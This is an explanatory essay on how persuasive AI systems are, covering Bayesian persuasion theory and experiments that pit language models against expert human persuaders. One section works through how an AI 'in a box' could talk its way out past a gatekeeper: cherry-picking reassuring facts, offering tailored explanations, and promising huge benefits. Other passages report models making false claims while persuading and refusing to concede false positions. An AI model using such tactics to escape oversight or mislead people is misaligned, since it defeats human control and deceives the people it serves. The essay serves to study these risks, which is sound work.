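In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Alexander's case of equally convincing arguments. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first study, belief rose 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants also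 rated the arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against.

Two other results are more encouraging. Belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of those who heard the case against a theory, but rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the model later corrected its own false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, though that correction depended on somebody knowing which claims were false and wanting to correct them.

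### When refusing pays

Whether to refuse advice you can't judge depends on what you stand to gain or lose. Suppose an adviser offers you investments that each gain you £1,000 if good and lose you £9,000 if bad. For £100 you can pay an honest expert who always knows which it is. The table shows your average result per offer.

| Share of offers that are good | Always accept | Always refuse | Always pay to check |
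|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −£4,000 | £0 | +£400 |
| 80% | −£1,000 | £0 | +£700 |
| 95% | +£500 | £0 | +£850 |
| 99.5% | +£950 | £0 | +£895 |

Without the expert, you should refuse unless more than 90% of the offers are good. If a good offer gains you G and a bad one costs you L, you should accept when the chance that it is good exceeds L / (G + L). A 55% or 66% chance of being right, as in the experiment, would be far too low. But with an adviser who is right 95% of the time, refusing everything costs you an average of £500 per offer. If offers are easy to check, it is usually a mistake to accept or refuse them without checking.

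Alexander's policy therefore suits people who can't check an argument, have a lot to lose and are dealing with a persuader who is often wrong. It is a bad policy for a pneumonia patient who turns down antibiotics because she can't follow the biochemistry, since she can still find out how people who take them usually fare.

A track record is less useful if the adviser can gain by being honest at first. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model gave participants either four right answers or four wrong ones. On a fifth question, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model talked 67% out of their right answer if its earlier advice had been good, and 21% if it had been bad. Learning the correct answers made people much better at refusing a source that had misled them, but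 worse at refusing one that had been reliable.

Participants who never learned the correct answers couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. The model persuaded 48% of them after four pieces of bad advice and 38% after four pieces of good advice, a difference that could be due to chance. People can't develop learned helplessness about arguments from mistakes they never discover.

Seeing only the adviser's answer, with no conversation, protected participants considerably. Even after four good answers from the adviser, only 25% of those who got feedback gave up their own answer when shown a bare answer, compared with 67% after a conversation. But the lack of conversation also seems to have made good advice harder to recognise. During the first four questions, participants without feedback who could discuss the adviser's positions accepted 81% of the true ones and 48% of the false ones. Those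 who saw bare answers accepted 25% and 32%. The difference between true and false positions was barely visible in the first conversation, so it may not be a simple effect of hearing arguments. Still, it suggests that people who refuse to hear reasons lose something that helps them recognise good advice.

### The prosecutor and the judge

People who listen with an open mind might hope to protect themselves by being perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far a persuader can influence such a listener. In one example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not. The judge only wants to be right, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 50%, and the model assumes she also convicts at exactly 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

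The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. By law, he must then report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that he designed it to get convictions.

Suppose a prosecutor brings 100 defendants before a judge, and 30 of them are guilty. If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt isn't enough to convict. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminating reports are about guilty people. That meets her standard, so she convicts all 60. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions without lying to her or deceiving her about anything.

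The trick works because the judge would have acquitted the other 40 anyway. The prosecutor loses nothing by clearing them completely, and doing so raises the probability of guilt among the rest to exactly 50%. He can't get a 61st conviction, because adding one more innocent person to that group would bring the probability below the judge's standard.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Call the listener's starting probability p, and the probability at which she will act t. Before she sees the evidence, the average of the beliefs she might end up with must equal p, because if she expected the evidence to make her surer on average, she should be surer already. Suppose she acts in a share C of cases. Her belief is at least t in those cases and at least zero in the others, so

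p ≥ C × t + (1 − C) × 0, and therefore C ≤ p / t.

If p is at least t, she acts without any persuasion, so the limit is 100%. For the judge, the limit is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI in his box is safe, and will open the box only if he becomes 90% sure that it is. The chance that he opens it is at most 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%. The chance that a harmful AI gets out is even lower. Out of 100,000 such boxes, 1,000 would hold safe AIs and 99,000 would hold harmful ones. He could open at most 1,111, and at least 90% of those would have to hold safe AIs, so at most 111 of the 99,000 harmful AIs would get out, or about one in 890.

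Intelligence doesn't appear in this calculation. A longer conversation doesn't help the persuader either, even if it can stop at the most favourable moment. If the assumptions hold, this is a good reason to think a listener can stay open to evidence and still be very hard to exploit.

But this limit depends on how accurate the listener's starting probability is. If 60% of the defendants were really guilty and the judge still believed it was 30%, the same investigation would lead the judge to convict about 77 in 100. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuaders and listeners who start with different beliefs. It gives conditions under which the persuader can gain for almost every pair of starting beliefs, even where he couldn't if they started with the same beliefs.

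In the model, the prosecutor also cannot change what the judge stands to gain or lose, as a bribe would, but an AI could promise the gatekeeper a great deal. The gatekeeper needs to be 90% sure that the box is safe because he thinks opening a harmful box would be nine times as bad as opening a safe one would be good. If the AI persuades him that the benefit of releasing it would be 99 times as large as the harm, his threshold drops to 1%, and he should open the box without any evidence that it is safe. This resembles a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over your wallet. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lives by its conclusion.

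### Evidence that somebody has selected

A far cleverer persuader would probably break the assumption that the listener understands how the persuader got the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor reports a forensic test that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates only 5% of innocent people. If the judge thinks he ran only that test, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90%. But he ran twenty independent tests of this kind and reported one that incriminated the defendant. An innocent person has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of failing at least one of the twenty, so the probability of guilt is only about 40%, and she should acquit.

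Every result he reports is true. The judge would convict no one if she knew about the other nineteen tests, but she doesn't, so he now gets about 75 convictions from 100 defendants, more than the supposed maximum of 60.

The gatekeeper has the same problem on a larger scale. To go from 1% to 90% confidence that the AI is safe, he needs evidence that is 891 times as likely to come from a safe AI as from a harmful one. A harmful AI could still supply evidence that looks this strong. If there are 10,000 independent facts about its past behaviour, and each has a one in 891 chance of looking that reassuring by luck, about eleven of them will, and the AI needs to mention only one. The more a persuader knows, the more facts it can choose from, and the less able the listener is to guess what it left out.

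Costello and colleagues' results suggest that honesty about each fact isn't enough in practice either. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, it promoted conspiracy theories about two-thirds less effectively, but belief still rose by about 4.6 points. Some of that rise may have come from the 6% of its claims that were still plainly false, but true claims can also mislead if someone selects them for that purpose.

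A persuader can also mislead people without choosing the evidence, by telling them how to interpret what they already know. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analyse listeners who accept whichever explanation best fits the facts they have. Someone who has heard the true explanation can still be badly misled if it happens to fit those facts poorly and a false one fits better. In this model, a persuader with many listeners does best by privately giving each one a different explanation, which is easy for a machine that talks to each person separately.

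The economist Chiara Aina shows in *Tailored Stories* that such listeners' beliefs no longer have to average out to where they started. For example, a politician might tell supporters before an election that a win will prove the people are behind him and a loss will prove that somebody rigged the vote. If they accept the story that fits the result, they will be more confident in him either way. An AI could likewise tell the gatekeeper that a clean record shows it is safe, and that a record with a few mistakes shows it has nothing to hide. Once a listener accepts explanations like these as they come up, the limit of p / t no longer holds.

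In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), the economist Tadepalli asked AI safety researchers whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from AI without being misled by it. Eric Neyman replied that getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes, is the bigger challenge. He also pointed out that the model requires a list of every possible state of the world in advance. The judge has only two to consider, but a gatekeeper might hear a possibility he had never thought of and so have no starting probability for it. Charlie Steiner added that an AI might be able to get the judge to do something other than reason correctly from the evidence.

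The gatekeeper could protect himself better by picking which tests to run, or drawing them at random, so that the AI can't show him only the flattering results. If he can't do that, and can't tell how many facts the AI searched through, he may do best to ignore what it tells him about itself. So Alexander's policy can be right even for someone who reasons perfectly.

### Arguing back

People usually resist persuasion by arguing. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and a colleague found that people argue less when they believe they are talking to a machine. In the study, which Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person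 and others believed they were talking to an AI.

Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks this is because arguing makes people come up with reasons for their beliefs, which strengthens them. People enjoy changing someone's mind, but many participants thought an AI had no real opinions, or had fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

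Three changes reduced the AI's advantage, and they fit this explanation. The advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, when they asked participants to try to persuade it, and when participants received a message they couldn't answer, whoever they thought had written it.

This makes Alexander's habit of nodding along look risky. Someone who says "that makes complete sense" and privately resolves to ignore the argument isn't arguing back, which may be one of the things that makes ignoring it possible. A gatekeeper might be safer if he thought of his job as persuading the AI to stay in the box. But arguing back strengthens mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones, so it protects people from being persuaded of truths as well as falsehoods. Whether people think they are talking to a machine doesn't always matter either. PsyPost's *AI conversations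 can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which conversations reduced such beliefs whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. Facts may have mattered more in those conversations than they do in a discussion about when to exercise.

Arguing back could also expose a false position by forcing the persuader to defend it. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, models gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for the truth, so a concession was excellent evidence that the model's position had been wrong. Models gave up false positions more often when the participant disagreed with them at the start.

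All of those concessions came from GPT-4.5, though. The newer GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of its false positions on the questions they kept. MIT Sloan reports a similar result from a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants. The harder the consultants challenged a language model's suggestion for a business case, the harder it defended its original answer. This is a reason to check the answer outside the chat.

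### Arguments that nobody can check

Nobody can check outside the chat whether it is wrong to eat animals, or how much the people alive today owe to future generations, the way they can eventually see whether a bridge stands or an investment makes money. Jones and colleagues could count how often GPT-5 won while defending a falsehood only because they knew the answers to their questions. Nobody can make that count for moral arguments, so nobody can say how strongly being convinced by one suggests that it is right.

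It is also hard to train a system to be right about such questions. A company could ask philosophers to rate its system's arguments and reward the ones they rate highly, but this would teach the system to convince philosophers, whether or not its arguments were correct. Even an honest and well-meaning system could reach a terrible moral conclusion by mistake and persuade everyone to adopt it.

Refusing to act on moral arguments has sometimes been wise. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had been studying the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States, and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, with Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, two of the most admired judges in American history, in the majority. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons,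 and the student considered him wrong about everything else. Butler could have been right to vote no even if he would have lost a debate with Holmes.

But opponents of slavery once made a moral argument that sounded strange, and the people who refused to listen to them were wrong. Alexander admits this drawback. He writes that people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false.

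A listener who doesn't want to refuse every moral argument can at least avoid acting on one in ways she couldn't undo. Giving up meat for a year is easy to reverse, but opening the box may not be. She could also repeat what Alexander did with the cranks by asking the system to argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion. If it convinces her again, she has learned that its arguments are no guide to the truth on that question. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence for the first conclusion than it seems, because the system could have argued badly for the second one on purpose.

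## Experiments that set AI systems against human persuaders

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitude shifts on political questions, so researchers don't need to know which side is right. They randomly assign people to persuaders, and their samples are large enough that chance has little effect on the results.

### The years of rough parity

In 2021 Noam Slonim and colleagues at IBM described a machine that could hold a live debate with a professional debater, though it couldn't debate as well as one. Two years later Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing intentions. Few of those experiments can have involved a modern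 chatbot, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022.

Language models also started out about as persuasive as people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants. Messages written by language models moved readers about as much as messages written by ordinary people, even on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

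Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases for studies that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. By May 2025, only seven studies met their standards, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons in total. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 less persuasive to 0.09 more. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the average lead was half a point, and the true lead is unlikely to be much more than two points.

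That average combines quite different studies. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies. Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out which differences mattered and found that models did relatively better in conversation. But they were estimating six numbers from twelve results, and the same calculation ranked GPT-3 as a better persuader than GPT-4, so their analysis is only weak evidence.

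One of the seven studies had already found AI more persuasive than humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. However, Claude became less persuasive as people kept encountering it, while the humans did not. The researchers suspected that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain.

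### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and used no human persuaders. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Among the models tested as their developers had released them, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, shifting attitudes by 11.8 points.

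The table shows how much difference various changes made to the shift.

| Change | Extra attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version, which is about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of a dozen draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
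| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because people have worried for years about machines that tailor propaganda to each voter. Of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, only *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, had tested tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, and none added more than a point. Tailoring helped much more when Rahman, Cowan and Desai had an AI argue about which stocks to prefer, perhaps because the right investment depends on a person's circumstances.

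Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. The researchers told some models to appeal to the listener's moral values and others to practise "deep canvassing", in which canvassers listen sympathetically and invite people to talk about their own experiences. Both groups were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best of everything they had tried would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

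A second large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned voters in real elections to talk to a model that backed one of the two leading candidates. Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that before the 2024 United States presidential election, a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Kamala Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and a model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. She said this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the two previous elections. Among more than 1,500 Canadians in the week before their 2025 election, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, but it fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts.

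Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) reports, so surprise can't explain why they changed their views. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the results go against the common view that political minds are exceedingly hard to change. The results look impressive beside Kalla and Broockman's best estimate that campaigns have no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. But that estimate was for campaigns in the field, where most people throw leaflets away, while the participants in the experiments had signed up to talk.

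### Chatbots against champions

Neither of the large 2025 studies could show whether AI was more persuasive than people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, since retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, which Clark called "definitive", ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

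In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, and a website randomly matched them with an AI or an available human persuader. The pair typed back and forth for up to ten turns, usually for about 15 minutes, and then the listener rated the position again. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was human. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a non-political topic, so enjoying a chat or answering the same questions twice cannot explain the results. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

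The researchers made an effort to find strong opponents for the AI. They held a three-week, four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues to use, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The most persuasive of them won £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

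After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Conversations | Their attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
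| Ordinary people | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points. The debaters managed roughly two-thirds as much before coaching, and ordinary people little more than a third. Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages with more facts, but their results improved so little that the gain could have been luck. AI was ahead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined. Its lead was largest with listeners who disagreed at the start: 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up, who had less room to move.

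No individual human seems to have matched the AI. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 9.9 points. Because a typical debater had only about 18 conversations and an ordinary persuader about eight, these estimates rely heavily on the average for each person's group and might miss an exceptionally persuasive person. But when the researchers also judged people only on their own results, just three of the 318 looked significantly better than the AI. Luck alone would have produced about 16 such results if all of them had been exactly as good as the AI.

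The debaters also differed too little from one another for the researchers to measure the variation. A world champion apparently had no great advantage over a semi-finalist in persuading a stranger online. It was still possible to be more persuasive than any of them, which is evidence against the idea that the best humans have reached the limit of persuasion, at least in 15-minute written exchanges about policy.

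In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some or all of a £1 bonus they had earned for taking part. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors over seven years. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude. People who talked to Claude were somewhat more likely to give anything, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

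This is good evidence that AI's lead extends beyond ratings on a scale, which listeners can change without giving anything up. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than giving £36.50, the average amount the firm's donors had given. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, since they normally rely on their voices and faces.

These experiments settle the weak version of the claim for one kind of task. Current AI persuades ordinary people more than experts do in text conversations about policy, when those people have agreed to talk. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) states the result about as narrowly, limiting it to "short text conversations". (The institute is a British government body, and several of the researchers work there.) Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople,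 negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders they tested. So might someone the listener already knows and trusts. Linch and Tadepalli also doubt that AI's lead carries over to ordinary life.

The middle version, in which people on their guard end up doing something serious they had refused to do, remains open. The listeners in these experiments hadn't resolved to refuse anything, and none stood to lose more than a pound.

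### Holding AI to human speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about a minute and a half to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers slowed some of the AI persuaders to about 92 seconds per message and had them write roughly as much as a debater.

The models didn't keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers reset it every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far, and p the share of the data they had already collected, the next day's target was

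ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p).

For instance, if they wanted 50 words but the first half of the messages averaged 60, they would ask for 40 from then on. The final average was 55.

When the AI had to write as slowly and as briefly as the coached debaters, its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

The researchers think the main reason is the number of factual claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely, and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and it was a better predictor than the number of words. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. When AI had to be brief and slow, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how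 much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

Schoenegger and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit these results. The AI used fewer words like "absolutely" and "certainly" than the human persuaders did, and it was still more persuasive after the researchers controlled for such words.

The explanation based on the number of claims is also uncertain, because nobody changed that number while keeping everything else the same. The limits also made the AI's messages shorter and slower, and made listeners rate it as more human. That last change could matter a lot. Listeners didn't know what they were talking to, but they could make a good guess if 300 words appeared in under a second. In Tomaino's study, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought their partner was a machine. Part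 of the fast AI's lead may therefore have come from listeners who saw no point in arguing with it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to think of objections.

The results for coached debaters fit poorly with the theory that making more claims is more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. If the counts are comparable, AI under the limits made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but was no more persuasive. Either the benefit of extra claims diminishes quickly, or each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive.

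### More words and better words

An irresistible argument would persuade nearly everyone who understood it, however slowly it was presented. AI's lead in these experiments was different because it depended on quantity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fact a persuader mentions has an independent 2% chance of persuading a particular listener. A persuader who mentions 12 facts has a 1 − 0.98^12, or 22%, chance of success, while one who mentions 37 equally good facts has a 53% chance. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible explanation of their results. Other possible explanations are that each claim adds a little, or that people take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. In all three cases, a persuader can win without finding a remarkable argument.

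The comparison at equal length comes closest to testing whether AI chose its words better than the experts did, and it showed no detectable advantage for AI on average. A persuader limited to ten words, as in Caplan's example, would gain nothing from being able to produce a lot of text quickly.

Human persuaders could probably gain some of this advantage. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting in chatbot text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs, or with a research team supplying material to one typist, might have done considerably better, though it would be expensive.

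Writing faster also stops helping at some point, because the other person has to read the message. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a 294-word message takes over a minute to read, though the AI produced it almost instantly. The reader wouldn't notice if the AI wrote ten times faster. It could write longer messages, but people skim and lose patience. To be much more persuasive in a conversation of the same length, a persuader would have to choose better words, and whether a stronger system could do that is a separate question.

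### False claims that nobody notices

If making more claims is what persuades people, a persuader has a reason to be careless about truth. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive systems were often among the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The instruction to use facts also raised its output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, so it may have run out of accurate ones.

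The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, AI that argued for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims than AI that argued for their opponents. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, blame imbalances in what the models "know", since the inaccuracies appeared despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

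Listeners in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims. After each conversation, they said how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A persuader's accurate claims alone predicted its success less well than all its claims together.

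This applies to the human persuaders as well, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans. A listener in a 15-minute chat about housing or immigration can't look everything up and has no particular reason to suspect one statistic more than another.

In experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, people who had talked to a model that promoted a theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did people whose model had argued against one, and they came away with more trust in AI. But when participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the conversations against a theory had made the posts considerably more accurate, while the conversations in favour had little effect. This suggests that it is easier to get people to half-believe a conspiracy theory than to get them to endorse it publicly.

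### What is left after several months

Some of the change in people's views lasted at least a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some of their 2025 participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after more than a month.

In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, 2,782 listeners rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on these listeners had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

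Most of the loss probably happens early. If the shift in opinion kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. The 40% and 14% figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with most people drifting back within weeks and a small part of the change lasting. Politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain the part that lasts. Psychologists have also found that people keep a new opinion longer when they have thought it through, which a rapid stream of 300-word messages may not encourage.

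The increase in donations also faded. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, people received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. The Claude group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvasser group, a difference that could easily be chance.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that wins someone over two days before an election only needs them to stay convinced until they vote. For a persuader that wants lasting believers, a shift of 1.9 points is a small gain from 15 minutes of persuasion.

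All these figures follow one conversation, or a few conversations about different issues. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same view from it hundreds of times, and nobody has tested whether that repetition would keep renewing the effect or weaken it. Claude's declining success with Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz-takers suggests the effect would weaken, but those people faced an opponent trying to win, while most people think of the chatbot they use every day as a helper.

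## Persuasion by AI outside experiments

The people in those experiments had agreed to talk, but nobody has agreed to answer a campaign's text messages or read a stranger's posts. If AI's advantage over expert persuaders carried over to ordinary life, elections and social media ought to show signs of it, since campaigns and intelligence agencies can use much the same models. In November 2026 Tadepalli looked for such signs and found almost none. He considered only direct attempts to give people information and opinions, because that is what the experiments measure, and left out other kinds of influence, such as an AI choosing what a social media platform shows its users.

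### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the US midterm elections, according to Tadepalli, who cites the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Deck (2026) gives the same sum in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and adds that it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so the 2024 figure was about $62,000 at most. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted $80 million by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and $137 million by mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

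The sum is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. The project counts ads that somebody "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, so an ad can qualify even if a human strategist wrote every word and the software only supplied a picture. AI ads also made up less than 3% of the more than $7 billion that campaigns had spent on ads by late October. And the AI systems that beat human experts did it in conversation, whereas an ad can't answer a viewer's objections.

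Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the AI ads (Tadepalli gives 90% as their share of the spending), and Republicans lost badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat among the main targets of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), won the Senate race in Texas. But conventional advertising didn't stop him either, though his side had paid for only about 30% of the Senate ads there in the four weeks to 25 October. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign ads of any kind have no effect on general elections, so anyone should have expected AI-made ones to fail, however persuasive chatbots are.

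Tadepalli puts most weight on the polls. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, a figure he takes from the Washington Post. This makes a large swing towards Republicans unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as misjudging who will vote, and an effect of half a point would be undetectable within a four-point error. If the ads changed people's minds in September, the October polls would already have included the effect.

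Chatbots that text voters are much closer to the experiments. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia, used one although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

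Tadepalli takes his best-known figure from the CBS report. One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* has higher figures from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting. Santalucia said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. For every 100,000 people a campaign texts, the two accounts imply:

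| Account | People who reply | People who keep talking |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1,700 | 170–340 |
| Vector Political | 5,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 |

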